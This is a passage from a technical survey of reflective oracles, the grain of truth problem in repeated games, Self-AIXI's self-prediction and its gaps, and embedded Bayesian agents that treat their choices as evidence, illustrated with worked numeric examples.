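This freedom resolves the contradiction. Suppose Contrary asks the oracle whether Contrary outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability $r$, Contrary outputs 1 with probability $1 - r$. If $r$ were below 1/2, $1 - r$ would be above it, so the oracle would have to answer yes with certainty, making $r = 1$. If $r$ were above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer no, making $r = 0$. The only consistent value is $r = 1/2$, so every reflective oracle answers this query by tossing a fair coin. If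 Contrary asked about 0.7 instead, the same reasoning would give $r = 0.3$, and Contrary would output 1 with probability 0.7.

A program can use the oracle to estimate any output probability by repeatedly halving the range it could lie in. If $T$ outputs 1 with probability 0.62, the oracle returns yes at 0.5, no at 0.75, no at 0.625 and yes at 0.5625. These four queries narrow the range to a width of one sixteenth, and more queries would narrow it further. But a program can't confirm that it has found the exact value, because at that value the oracle may return either answer.

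Some machines can run forever without giving an output. Suppose $T$ outputs 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 with probability 0.3, and otherwise never finishes. The two conditions require the oracle to answer yes for $p$ below 0.5 and no for $p$ above 0.7, but leave the answers in between open. Cole Wyeth, Marcus Hutter, Jan Leike and Jessica Taylor use a stricter definition in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. The oracle must pick a single cutoff $q$ in that range, answer yes below it and no above it, and randomise only at $q$ itself. It therefore treats $T$ as a machine that outputs 1 with probability $q$ and 0 otherwise. This is useful because no procedure can list all the machines that always finish and no others. Under the stricter definition, a list of all machines can be used instead, because each one is assigned probabilities that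 sum to 1.

An agent with two actions can find the better one with a single query. Suppose the actions have expected utilities $u_0$ and $u_1$, both between 0 and 1. Fallenstein and colleagues define a machine that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{u_1 - u_0 + 1}{2}$$

which is above one half exactly when action 1 is better. With utilities of 0.7 for action 1 and 0.6 for action 0, it is 0.55. The agent asks whether the probability exceeds one half, takes action 1 on a yes and takes action 0 on a no. If the actions are equally good, the oracle may answer at random, which does no harm. The machine in the query may simulate a world full of similar agents. Each of them makes one query and then acts, so the simulation finishes.

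### Why such an oracle exists

The definition is circular, since the oracle's answers must fit the machines' outputs, which depend on the oracle's answers. To show that some set of answers fits, Wyeth and colleagues set up two infinite tables. One gives the probability of a yes for every query. The other gives, for every machine at every stage of its computation, the probability that it will output 1. (The full proof allows more than two outputs.) They then define how to revise the tables:

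1. A machine about to output 1 gets probability 1, and a machine about to output 0 gets probability 0.
2. A machine about to take an ordinary step gets the probability listed for its state after the step.
3. A machine about to toss a coin or consult the oracle gets the average over the possible results, weighted by their probabilities.
4. A query gets the answer yes if the machine's listed probability is above $p$ and no if it is below. If the two are equal, any probability of a yes is allowed.

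If a pair of tables is one of its own permitted revisions, it describes a reflective oracle. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a pair exists. The theorem requires that every pair has at least one permitted revision, that any blend of two permitted revisions is also permitted, and that limits of permitted revisions are permitted.

These requirements can be satisfied because answers can be randomised, as Contrary illustrates. On a graph of the probability of a yes against Contrary's probability of outputting 1, the required answers stay at 0 and then jump to 1 at one half. Contrary's behaviour is a straight line that falls from 1 to 0, and it would pass through the gap at the jump without meeting the required answers. Allowing any probability of a yes at one half fills the gap with a vertical segment, which the line must cross.

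For a finite set of queries, Fallenstein and colleagues give a more concrete proof based on Nash equilibria. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player could do better by changing strategy alone. They construct a game with one player for each query. That player chooses yes or no, and yes has the higher payoff exactly when the machine's probability exceeds $p$. Extra players copy these choices so that a machine can consult the oracle several times and get independent answers. For ten queries about machines that each consult the oracle at most three times, the game needs 70 players. Any equilibrium gives a correct set of answers, as long as the machines consult the oracle only on queries in the set.

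### Approximating the oracle

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) proved that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce a sequence of guesses that converges to each of the oracle's answers. One can stop the program at any time and use its latest guess, but there is no way to know how close that guess is.

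Their program searches a tree of partial oracles. At level $k$, a partial oracle answers the first $k$ queries on a fixed list, with each probability rounded to a multiple of $2^{-k}$. The program runs the machines in those queries for $k$ steps, using these answers, and rejects the partial oracle if the results contradict it. It then tries to extend a surviving partial oracle to the next level, and backtracks if every extension fails. Because a reflective oracle exists, the tree has an infinite branch. Each level contains finitely many candidates, so the program can backtrack to it only finitely many times, and its answers eventually settle.

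Leike and colleagues also show that reflective oracles cannot serve as halting oracles, because their random answers remove too much information. Some reflective oracles are not limit-computable. Wyeth and colleagues note that the missing outputs an oracle fills in for a machine that never finishes can follow any pattern, including patterns that no program could approximate.

### The grain of truth problem

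An agent that can model itself can also model others like it, and this solves an old problem in game theory. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that Bayesian players in an infinitely repeated game eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium if each player's prior has a grain of truth, meaning that it gives positive weight to the strategies the others actually use. The problem is to find a large class of strategies that can satisfy this condition. Each player plays a best response to its beliefs over the class, so the class must also contain that best response. Otherwise the other players' priors give it no weight.

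Some small classes of strategies contain a best response to any mixture of their own members. One example, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, is the class of strategies $g_t$, which cooperate until step $t$, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. Two players who choose best responses from this class end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever after some point. But Leike and colleagues note that the class loses this property if one adds tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, because the best response to the larger class lies outside it.

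Adding the missing strategy doesn't solve the problem. Meulemans and colleagues explain that expanding one player's set of possible strategies changes the other player's beliefs and therefore that player's best response, and the new best response may also be missing. Including all strategies doesn't work either, because the set is uncountable, so no prior can give positive weight to every member.

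Several theorems suggested that no interesting class could work. By Wyeth and colleagues' account, John Nachbar (1997 and 2005) considered repeated games in which a predictable player is at a disadvantage, such as matching pennies. He proved that no class of strategies has all of these properties:

- Learnability: each player learns to predict the others.
- Caution and symmetry: the class is closed under simple changes, such as swapping the names of two actions.
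- Purity: for each randomising strategy, the class contains a deterministic one that takes only actions to which the randomising strategy gives more than some fixed probability.
- Consistency: each player always has a nearly best response in the class.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young (2001) gave another argument against the idea. They added a small random number, drawn from a continuous range, to each payoff. Rational players randomise only between actions of exactly equal value, and exact equality now has probability zero, so the players don't randomise. If they learned to predict each other, each would exploit the other's predictable moves, so they must fail either to learn or to act on what they have learned.

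### How reflective oracles solve it

Fallenstein and colleagues first showed, in 2015, that agents who choose by the one-query method always play a Nash equilibrium in games played only once. The same year, Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Taylor extended reflective oracles to agents that act over many steps. Leike and colleagues then solved the grain of truth problem in 2016.

Their class contains every environment that a machine can compute with access to one fixed reflective oracle, with the oracle filling in any missing probabilities. This includes all ordinary computable environments. A mixture over the class also belongs to the class, because a machine can use the oracle to work out the probabilities it needs. For every environment in the class, some machine with the oracle can play an optimal policy by using queries like the one above to compare actions. A machine with the oracle can therefore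 act as a Bayesian agent that learns over the whole class. This means that a world made of a computable game and several such agents is also in the class, and each agent gives positive weight to the world it is actually in.

Nachbar's theorem does not apply to the class because the class lacks purity. Wyeth and colleagues show this with another contrary program. At step $t$, it queries the oracle about the $t$-th machine on the list of all machines and does the opposite of the answer. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on the list. If it is number 50, the contrary program is certain to act differently at step 50. So every deterministic strategy in the class takes, at some step, an action that the contrary program has no chance of taking.

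Foster and Young's argument fails for a different reason. The class is countable, so it can't include payoffs shifted by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle can also make two actions exactly equal in value, because it sets the outputs of machines that never finish, and these outputs affect the players' beliefs. This answer works only for payoffs that a machine with the oracle can compute, so it doesn't show that players would learn to predict each other if the payoffs contained the kind of noise that Foster and Young describe.

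The 2016 paper stated that Kalai and Lehrer's result followed immediately, provided that every agent knows the game and knows that the others are Bayesian. Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the 2016 paper, object that it neither constructed the class of strategies the result needs nor proved that the conditions hold. They construct the class, prove that the conditions hold, and show that players need not know that the others are Bayesian. They also extend reflective oracles from two symbols to any finite number and add an application to Self-AIXI, the agent that is uncertain about its own policy.

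Priors favouring short programs complicated the repair because their weights usually sum to less than one, so a mixture that uses them isn't quite a strategy. Wyeth and colleagues construct a machine that refers to its own description and calculates as if the oracle had already filled in the missing probability. The resulting strategy gives every sequence of moves at least as much probability as the incomplete mixture does, which is enough for the convergence proof.

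### Games the players know

The 2025 theorem for known games applies to any number of players who repeat the same game forever. Each player knows its own payoffs, which a program can compute from the current round's actions, and sees everyone's actions. Each models every opponent with the mixture over all strategies in the class and plays a best response. With probability one, for any margin $\varepsilon$, play from some time on closely resembles an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by switching strategy.

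Players start out with no reason to play an equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to choose at random, but a player who has seen an opponent choose rock most of the time will choose paper. Players reach equilibrium only as they learn about each other. Their eventual randomising is surprising, since a Bayesian player always has some deterministic best response. With reflective oracles, that deterministic response may not be in the class, and the players' random choices come from the oracle's answers when actions are tied.

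The theorem does not determine which equilibrium the players will reach. A repeated prisoner's dilemma has equilibria in which both players always defect, so the theorem does not guarantee cooperation.

### Games the players must discover

Bayesian players can play badly if they don't know the game, even with a grain of truth. In an example from Leike and colleagues, two agents play matching pennies without knowing it. One repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the other always plays heads. Either could win every round by adapting to the other. But each agent's prior gives a very high probability that departing from its routine would lose it all future reward, so neither ever departs and discovers that the danger isn't real.

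Thompson sampling avoids this trap. The agent draws one hypothesis at random, with probabilities given by its current beliefs, and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. Then it updates its beliefs and draws again. If the agent assigns 99% probability to the hypothesis that leaving its routine would be a disaster, it will still act on some other hypothesis in about one draw in a hundred. A purely Bayesian agent with the same beliefs might never leave its routine.

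To test each hypothesis fairly, the agent has to follow it until discounting has reduced the weight of the remaining future to a small fraction of its present value. This threshold shrinks over time. With a discount factor of 0.9, a threshold of one tenth requires following the hypothesis for 22 steps, and a threshold of one hundredth requires 44.

Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in the sense that the expected gap between the agent's value and the best possible value shrinks to zero. Leike and colleagues use this to prove that agents converge to equilibrium in unknown games, and Wyeth and colleagues prove it again with their more general oracles. In any computable game, if the players use certain limit-computable strategies, the probability that each player is within $\varepsilon$ of its best response approaches one for any margin $\varepsilon$. The game need not repeat, and the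 players need not know at the start that other players exist. To compute its strategy, an agent needs a prior whose weights sum to exactly one and which it can calculate to any chosen precision. Otherwise it might fail to draw a hypothesis.

This equilibrium is weaker than what players could reach if they knew each other's strategies from the start, because players who have to learn the game do not find out about the parts they never visit. Informed players can respond optimally even in situations that never arise.

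Exploration can also do permanent harm, for example when an agent disables itself. Meulemans and colleagues point out that such an agent still counts as optimal, because every policy is equally good once its actions no longer make any difference. Agents can therefore converge to a best response and still do badly.

### The reflective universal inductor

Meulemans and colleagues propose an alternative to reflective oracles, the reflective universal inductor. It is a mixture over machines that may consult an oracle about the mixture itself:

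$$\rho = \sum_M w_M\, \lambda_M$$

Here $w_M$ is the prior weight of machine $M$, and $\lambda_M$ gives the probabilities of its outputs. Each machine generates a whole history, including the agent's own actions. A query consists of a bit $b$, a history $h$ and a number $p$. The oracle must return yes if $\rho(b \mid h) > p$ and no if $\rho(b \mid h) < p$, and may randomise if the two are equal. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a suitable oracle exists for every universal prior that a program can approximate from below.

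| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| What a query is about | The output of any one machine | The next bit predicted by the mixture |
| Probability that a machine never finishes | The oracle may assign it to any output | Does not count towards the mixture |
| Priors | Agents may have different ones | All agents have the same one |
| Use of the oracle | Unlimited | The machine must set a maximum for each bit before its first query |
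| Planning | Can cover an unlimited future | Covers a finite number of steps, with small errors |

The inductor is closer to ordinary Bayesian prediction than a reflective oracle is, because machines that produce no output don't influence its forecasts. With a reflective oracle, such machines can shift the forecasts arbitrarily. Meulemans and colleagues don't regard this as a serious drawback if the real environment always produces an output, since the forecasts then still converge to the truth. For an agent that has to look far ahead, the inductor's limits on queries and planning seem a more serious drawback. Agents using the inductor can compensate for these limits by planning further ahead and more accurately over time, and they then converge to a form of embedded equilibrium.

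### One oracle for everyone

Both constructions require all the agents to consult the same oracle, which can determine choices that appear to be the agents' own. Suppose two drivers each choose the left or the right side of the road and do well only if they choose the same side. In the game's three Nash equilibria, both choose left, both choose right, or both toss a coin and collide half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that for every Nash equilibrium of such a one-shot game, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it. The drivers' equilibrium therefore depends on the oracle, even though they reason identically in all three cases. In repeated games, the players' priors and experience also affect the result, but the oracle still determines how ties between actions are broken.

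Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify for separate players. They suggest it may be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind. They also argue that one agent can sensibly use the same oracle to model itself and its environment, and that the environment need not actually consult an oracle. This is a good defence of the oracle as a way for one agent to model itself, but it doesn't justify the assumption for two strangers who have never agreed on an oracle. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that the agents have a "precomputed consistency" and leave removing it to future work.

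### The cost of an answer

Something can be limit-computable and still be far from practical to compute. Level ten of the search tree contains about $10^{30}$ partial oracles, each covering only ten queries about machines that run for at most ten steps. The program may not have to visit them all, but it has no way to detect when its answers have stopped changing.

Wyeth and colleagues say they use computability theory only as a conceptual tool, but Leike and colleagues suggest that the approximation could lead to practical methods. Meulemans and colleagues see a practical counterpart in a neural network trained on records of agents that predict one another, because it can make forecasts without simulating other agents. However, they expect any such approximation to lose the grain of truth, and they don't know how much worse its predictions would be.

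The convergence theorems guarantee that the players will eventually get near equilibrium and stay there, but they also give no way to calculate when. Meulemans and colleagues partly address this for an agent that predicts with a simplicity prior and a reflective oracle. Its total prediction loss over all time is at most the length, in bits, of the shortest description of its world, including the other agents. If that length is 1,000 bits, the expected loss can reach a tenth of a bit on at most 10,000 steps. The bound doesn't determine when those steps will occur, and it limits prediction errors but not the reward the agent loses by acting on them.

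## How does an agent choose when it must predict its own actions?

An agent that predicts its own actions can take whichever action looks best, assuming it will then behave as predicted. This avoids most of the planning, but makes its choice depend on how much it trusts itself. If the agent uses a single model for both itself and the rest of the world, its choice also becomes evidence about what other agents will do.

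### Self-AIXI

Self-AIXI, which Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues introduced in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), keeps two mixtures. The first, $\xi$, predicts observations, as AIXI's mixture does. The second, $\zeta$, predicts the agent's own actions. It contains the policies $\pi$ that the agent might be following, each with a weight $\omega(\pi \mid h)$, and gives action $a$ the probability

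$$\zeta(a \mid h) = \sum_\pi \omega(\pi \mid h)\, \pi(a \mid h)$$

After each action, Bayes' rule shifts weight towards the policies that predicted it. The agent computes values with almost the same recursion as a planning agent, but with an average where the planning agent has a maximum:

$$v(h) = u(h) + \gamma \sum_a \zeta(a \mid h)\, v(ha), \qquad v(ha) = \sum_o \xi(o \mid ha)\, v(hao)$$

Self-AIXI then takes the action with the highest $v(ha)$. AIXI searches for the best action at every future step, while Self-AIXI searches only at the present step and predicts its own later actions.

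Catt and colleagues wanted to explain a technique that already worked in practice. A planning agent throws away most of its calculations after each observation and starts again. DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaZero and MuZero save some of that effort by training a network to predict the moves that their search recommends. Self-AIXI similarly predicts its own actions, then chooses one that it estimates to be at least as good as the average of those predicted. It updates its predictions using that choice, so its next choice starts from a better prediction.

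In tests, a version of Self-AIXI that runs on an ordinary computer earned more reward than a similar version of AIXI in three environments and the same amount in two others.

### The agent that quits

Suppose an agent faces the same task every morning. It can quit, which pays 0.3 and ends the task, or start, which pays nothing yet. If it starts, it can then finish, which pays 1, or give up, which pays nothing. (Discounting makes no difference here, so the example leaves it out.)

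AIXI would start, because the best second action is worth 1. Self-AIXI instead values starting by predicting its own second action. If $\zeta$ assigns a 20% probability to its finishing once it has started, then starting is worth 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, and it quits. It would start only if that probability were above 30%.

The forecast is wrong, because an agent that had started would compare 1 with 0 and finish. But this agent never starts, so it never gets evidence against the forecast. Suppose the 20% comes from two hypotheses that each give the agent a 1% chance of starting on any morning. One, with weight 0.2, predicts that it would finish if it started, and the other, with weight 0.8, predicts that it would give up. Each morning the agent doesn't start, Bayes' rule multiplies both weights by 0.99, so their ratio stays at one to four.

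A grain of truth, meaning that $\zeta$ also contains the agent's true policy, doesn't help. The true policy always quits, and it soon has nearly all the weight. But it gives starting a probability of zero, so it contributes nothing to the forecast of what would happen if the agent started.

### The gap in the convergence proof

The main theorem of Catt and colleagues states that Self-AIXI's value converges, in expectation, to the best value that AIXI could reach from the same history. The proof has three steps:

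1. If Self-AIXI's own policy is among the policies in $\zeta$, its self-predictions become accurate along the history that actually occurs.
2. The best action at the present step is then worth hardly more than the predicted one.
3. An agent that can't gain much by changing one action is close to optimal.

The third step fails for the agent that quits. Changing this morning's action would, by its own forecasts, lower its value from 0.3 to 0.2. It has to change its action and its forecast together to reach the best plan.

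Catt and colleagues close the gap with an assumption that they call "sensible off-policy". Define the shortfall after a history as the best possible value from there minus the value the agent expects from there. The assumption requires the average shortfall after any action, including those the agent doesn't take, to be less than $1/\gamma$ times the shortfall on the agent's actual path. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the shortfall after another action must be less than about 11% larger. The agent that quits has no shortfall for the rest of the morning, since there is nothing left to gain. Had it started, its shortfall would be 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, which exceeds $1/\gamma$ times zero. Catt and colleagues conjecture that only exotic classes of environments violate the assumption, but this ordinary two-step task violates it.

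In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) objects that the assumption is "inscrutable and essentially assumes the conclusion". In an example that Wyeth credits to a forum contributor called Diffractor, an agent wants to reach another island. It is an excellent swimmer, but it would much rather stay put than drown. If it isn't sure whether it would swim or let itself sink once in the water, it may never jump in. The assumption amounts to giving the agent the knowledge that it would swim, although it has never been in the water.

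The theorem also needs Self-AIXI's policy to be in its own class of policies. Catt and colleagues list this as a limitation because they had no example of such a class. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* uses a reflective oracle to construct one, which repairs the first step of the proof but not the third.

Wyeth proposed a more transparent condition, that the agent is nearly certain of both its environment and its own policy. This was supposed to guarantee nearly optimal behaviour in a deterministic environment, but Wyeth later marked the theorem as broken because the agent can undervalue actions it doesn't take. For example, the agent that quits may be 99.9% certain, correctly, that its policy is to quit, but what it expects to happen if it starts depends entirely on the 0.1% probability it gives to other policies.

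### When self-distrust is correct

A designer could prevent all this by making the agent plan ahead and assume that it will carry out its plans, as AIXI does. Wyeth illustrates the drawback with an example from Samuel Alexander. A robot is cleaning up a nuclear disaster site, and in some rooms the radiation flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. An agent that predicts its own actions would learn that it misbehaves there and stay out.

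The robot that stays out and the agent that quits reason in the same way. Only the robot's forecast about itself is true, but neither can tell from its own reasoning whether its forecast is right. Economists have found the same problem in people. Robert Strotz suggested in 1955 that people whose preferences will change should choose only among plans that they will later be willing to carry out. To follow this advice, they must know what they will later be willing to do.

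### Repair by exploration

In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee repair the theorem by making Self-AIXI explore as AIQI does, picking a random action with small probability $\tau$.

With two actions and $\tau = 0.01$, the agent that quits will start by accident about once in 200 mornings. It then finishes, unless another random choice stops it. Under the hypothesis that it would give up, finishing had a probability of only 0.005, so a single success raises its forecast of finishing from 20% to about 98%. From then on it starts every morning, apart from the occasional accident.

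The theorem no longer requires the assumption about actions not taken, but both mixtures must still have a grain of truth. If they do, then with probability one the agent's value eventually stays within a margin of the best possible value. This margin depends on the exploration rate and does not shrink to zero, because the agent never stops exploring.

The proof works because random choice gives every sequence of actions some chance of happening, so the agent's forecasts must become accurate even for sequences it would never otherwise choose. But that chance can be very small, and the agent may then need a very long record before its forecasts about a sequence are reliable. With the numbers above, a particular sequence of three actions is guaranteed only a one-in-eight-million chance.

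Exploration is also dangerous on the island. If sinking is one of two actions available in the water, and choosing it once is fatal, the agent will drown in about one of every 200 choices it makes there. A better method would explore where mistakes do little harm, but the agent would need to know where that is.

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, treat the original convergence result as proved under suitable assumptions, but agree that Self-AIXI must still explore enough. They propose a drive towards empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions determine what happens next. This drive would favour starting the task, which leaves two outcomes open, over quitting, which leaves none. It would also favour gaining power in general, which they consider a safety concern. However, their formula for the agent's choice includes the optimal policy,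 and an agent that could compute that policy would not need to predict itself.

### One mixture for the agent and its world

Self-AIXI learns about itself and its environment separately, whereas the embedded Bayesian agents of Meulemans and colleagues use a single mixture of hypotheses called universes. Each universe predicts the whole history, including the agent's actions, the observations and any other agents' behaviour. An agent can use this mixture with full planning or look one step ahead, as Self-AIXI does.

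Suppose it looks one step ahead. Write $w(\nu \mid h)$ for the weight of universe $\nu$, $\nu(a \mid h)$ for the probability that this universe gives to action $a$, and $v_\nu(ha)$ for the value that follows in it. Then

$$v(ha) = \sum_\nu \frac{w(\nu \mid h)\,\nu(a \mid h)}{\sum_{\nu'} w(\nu' \mid h)\,\nu'(a \mid h)}\; v_\nu(ha)$$

The fraction is the weight of $\nu$ after the agent has learned that it takes action $a$. The agent therefore follows evidential decision theory, since it evaluates each action as if it had just learned that it will take that action.

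The news is informative when other agents resemble this one. Meulemans and colleagues call this resemblance functional similarity and define it as information that the agents' policies share. Agents may be similar because they have a common origin, like copies of one program or organisms with the same genes, or because they separately arrived at the same solution to a problem. Earlier work on cooperation between similar agents usually let them read each other's source code or gave them a single number measuring their similarity. An embedded Bayesian agent can instead infer the similarity from its history.

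### The prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two agents play a prisoner's dilemma once, and these are the payoffs to one of them:

| | Other agent cooperates | Other agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

If the other agent's move matches this agent's with probability $q$, cooperating is worth $3q$ and defecting is worth $q + 5(1-q) = 5 - 4q$. Cooperating is therefore better when $q$ exceeds 5/7, or about 71%.

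The agent gets $q$ from its mixture. Suppose it gives weight 0.6 to universes in which the other agent is a twin that always makes the same move, and 0.4 to universes in which the other agent is a stranger that chooses by tossing a coin. It also thinks it is equally likely to cooperate or defect in either kind of universe. Before it considers an action, it expects the other agent to cooperate with probability 0.5. When it considers cooperating, it discards the universes in which it defects, including those in which both twins defect, so the probability that the other agent cooperates rises to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Cooperating is then worth 2.4 and defecting 1.8, so it cooperates. It would cooperate for any weight on twins above 3/7.

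An agent with separate mixtures for itself and its environment reasons differently. Suppose that in all its environments, the other agent's move does not depend on the first agent's present action. If the other agent cooperates with probability $p$, cooperating is worth $3p$ and defecting is worth $5p + (1-p) = 1 + 4p$, so defecting is worth more for any $p$.

Wyeth argues that this difference is smaller than it looks. If both kinds of agent draw their hypotheses from everything that a machine with a reflective oracle can compute, their mixtures agree up to a constant factor, because an environment's response may depend on the action just taken. After a hundred rounds in which the other player's move matched its own, Self-AIXI would expect the next to match too, as if its own move caused the other player's. Similarly, an embedded Bayesian agent that meets only strangers will learn that its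 moves are not evidence about theirs. The two designs mostly differ in what they expect before they have much evidence, which can decide the result of a game played only once.

### Embedded equilibria

In a Nash equilibrium, the other players' strategies stay fixed when one player considers a change. Two agents that treat their own choices as evidence need another definition, and Meulemans and colleagues give two:

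- In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs about the universe, including its beliefs about itself and about how its actions correlate with those of others.
- In an embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response given how similar the agents really are.

The only Nash equilibrium of the one-shot dilemma is for both agents to defect. If both believe that $q$ is 0.8, both cooperate, and this is a subjective embedded equilibrium. If they are in fact copies of each other, it is also an embedded equilibrium. But suppose one agent has misjudged the other, which would have cooperated whatever the first agent did. The first agent would then have received 5 instead of 3 by defecting. It never discovers its mistake, because it sees the other cooperate as it expected.

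Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded Bayesian agents with a grain of truth converge to a subjective embedded equilibrium, up to a small margin $\varepsilon$. Either a reflective oracle or their reflective universal inductor can provide the grain of truth. The theorem cannot guarantee more than a subjective equilibrium because a grain of truth makes forecasts accurate for what happens, but an agent may still be wrong about what would have happened had it acted differently. The agent above keeps quitting for the same reason. Two agents that begin with $q = 0.5$ will both defect, and seeing each other defect gives them no reason to think that cooperation would have been met with cooperation.

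### Similar agents in simple universes

Whether agents cooperate depends partly on the beliefs they start with. Meulemans and colleagues argue that a prior favouring simple universes already favours similar agents, because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description: the second agent can reuse most of the first one's description. They prove that under such a prior, the agent's policy and its environment always share some information.

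A rough calculation shows how much this favours cooperation. Suppose each agent takes 1,000 bits to describe, the rest of the universe takes 500, and specifying that the second agent is a copy of the first takes ten. A universe with a copy then takes 1,510 bits, and a universe with two unrelated agents takes 2,500. The universe with the copy gets $2^{990}$ times as much weight as any particular universe with an unrelated second agent. But there may be as many as $2^{1000}$ possible unrelated agents, in which case the universes containing them together outweigh the one with the copy by about a thousand to one.

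The theorem alone won't make an agent cooperate with a stranger. It gives the possibility that the stranger is a copy enough initial weight for evidence to make it likely. If unrelated agents match this agent's moves half the time, each match doubles the odds in favour of a copy. Ten matches would bring the odds to about even, which is enough for cooperation with the payoffs above. But this works only if the agent's own moves vary. If both agents have always cooperated, the record fits equally well with an opponent that cooperates with everyone, and the best reply to that opponent is to defect.

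### Should an agent treat its choice as evidence?

A causal decision theorist will object that the agent's move does not change the other agent's. Defecting pays more whatever the other agent does, so the cooperator gives up money for the sake of good news. Such reasoning can be silly. If a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats, someone might refuse to pet a cat because petting it would be evidence of infection, even though refusing does not change whether they are infected.

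Meulemans and colleagues reply that an agent inside the world cannot treat its decision as an independent intervention, because the decision comes from a process that may also be running elsewhere. An agent that ignored this would discard accurate information about what similar agents will do. They also cite examples from the philosopher Arif Ahmed in which causal decision theory, unlike evidential decision theory, leads to choices that are inconsistent over time.

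This is persuasive for twins, since two copies that reason evidentially both get 3 and two that reason causally both get 1. It is less persuasive when the similarity is statistical. An agent with $q = 0.8$ may be facing a stranger, in which case cooperating lowers its payoff and achieves nothing. The evidential theorist accepts that loss because the policy does better on average over the universes the agent considers possible.

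Readers raised another limitation in an online discussion of the work by Meulemans and colleagues. They described it as a mathematically rigorous evidential decision theory for embedded agents, but an "updateful" one, meaning that the agent revises its beliefs after each observation and chooses based on the revised beliefs. Some decision theorists think an agent should instead follow the policy it would have chosen before it observed anything.

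### Actions that the agent is sure not to take

If an agent assigns probability zero to an action, its expectations conditional on that action are undefined. Wyeth answers that this cannot happen with a universal mixture, which gives every finite history positive probability. The mixture can still assign an action a probability very close to zero, and Wyeth leaves open what happens then. The agent's expectations about such an action come from hypotheses that its history has almost ruled out, so they may be badly wrong.

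Exploration keeps the probability away from zero, but it can destroy cooperation between similar agents. Suppose twins usually cooperate, but each independently picks a random move 1% of the time. When one defects by accident, the other nearly always cooperates, so defecting earns 4.98 on average, while cooperating earns 2.99. Agents that learn from this record without separating accidents from choices will conclude that defecting is better. Once both defect, accidental cooperation earns almost nothing, so they keep defecting.

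If an agent marked which of its actions were random, as Hibbard's agent can, those actions would not tell it what a deliberate change would lead to, which an evidential agent needs to know. The repair that works for Self-AIXI therefore doesn't easily extend to embedded Bayesian agents that rely on their similarity to each other. Kim and Lee prove that several agents of their AIQI design, which explores in the same way, converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium.

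### Distrust that sustains itself

The agent that quits has a false belief about itself, but a true belief can also trap an agent. We can treat each day's version of an agent as a separate player in a game, with the same utility function as the others. A dull routine is worth 0.3 a day and a better job is worth 1 a day. Every version follows the same rule: keep to the routine, but do nothing if any earlier version has left it.

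With a discount factor of 0.9, keeping to the routine forever is worth 0.3 / (1 − 0.9) = 3. Leaving it is worth 1, because all later versions will then earn nothing. Given correct beliefs about its successors, each version therefore does best to keep to the routine. The versions are in a Nash equilibrium, so none can gain by switching alone, although the value would be 10 if they all took the better job.

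The threat is not credible in the game-theoretic sense. A version of the agent in the punishment phase could earn 1 by taking the better job that day, and it would lose nothing, since its successors would do nothing in any case. An agent that maximises value at every step, like Self-AIXI, would therefore not carry out the punishment. But it might believe that it would, and its years of routine would give it no evidence against that belief. An accidental departure would free such an agent from the routine, whereas an agent that really does follow the rule would earn nothing from then on.

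People handle situations like this by binding themselves, for instance by putting the alarm clock across the room. In *No Selves, No Consciousness*, Bennett (2026) argues that an agent must be able to bind itself as well as predict itself. Bennett analyses a game in which one player must decide whether to trust a second, who could later exploit that trust. If the second player can't remove its option to exploit, the first player doesn't trust it in the only credible equilibrium. In Bennett's simulations, promises that required no sacrifice produced no trust unless some players were known to be honest. When the second player could make a one-time sacrifice to bind itself, it won trust in 44% of cases if the benefit lasted one step and in 95% if it lasted five.

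### Bennett's criticism of simplicity

Bennett also questions the prior. The theory of embedded Bayesian agents gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions, but the length of a description depends on the programming language, or reference machine. The calculation above used ten bits to specify a copy. It might take 200 in a language with no convenient way of copying, and an agent would then need about 200 matching moves instead of ten before it took the idea of a twin seriously.

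Results about AIXI support this criticism. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter prove that an agent that is optimal under one universal prior can score close to zero, the lowest possible score, under another. They also prove that any computable policy, even doing nothing, comes close to the best possible score under some universal prior.

Bennett's alternative comes from Stack Theory, Bennett's general account of learning and selfhood. It is to choose the weakest hypothesis, meaning the one that leaves open the most possible completions. In randomly generated toy problems, the weakest and the shortest hypothesis differed about 31% of the time. When all later constraints were equally likely, choosing the shortest reduced the odds of still being right by an average of 13 bits, a factor of about 8,000, while choosing the weakest lost nothing. When the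 constraints were not equally likely, the losses were about 7.3 bits for the shortest and 0.2 bits for the weakest.

The numbers in the first comparison are less impressive than they look, because Bennett proves that weakness is optimal when all the possibilities are equally likely. The second comparison is better evidence, though it concerns small artificial problems. The definition of weakness counts completions within the language that a chosen vocabulary generates, so a different vocabulary could change the count, although Bennett holds that weakness, unlike length, does not depend on an encoding.

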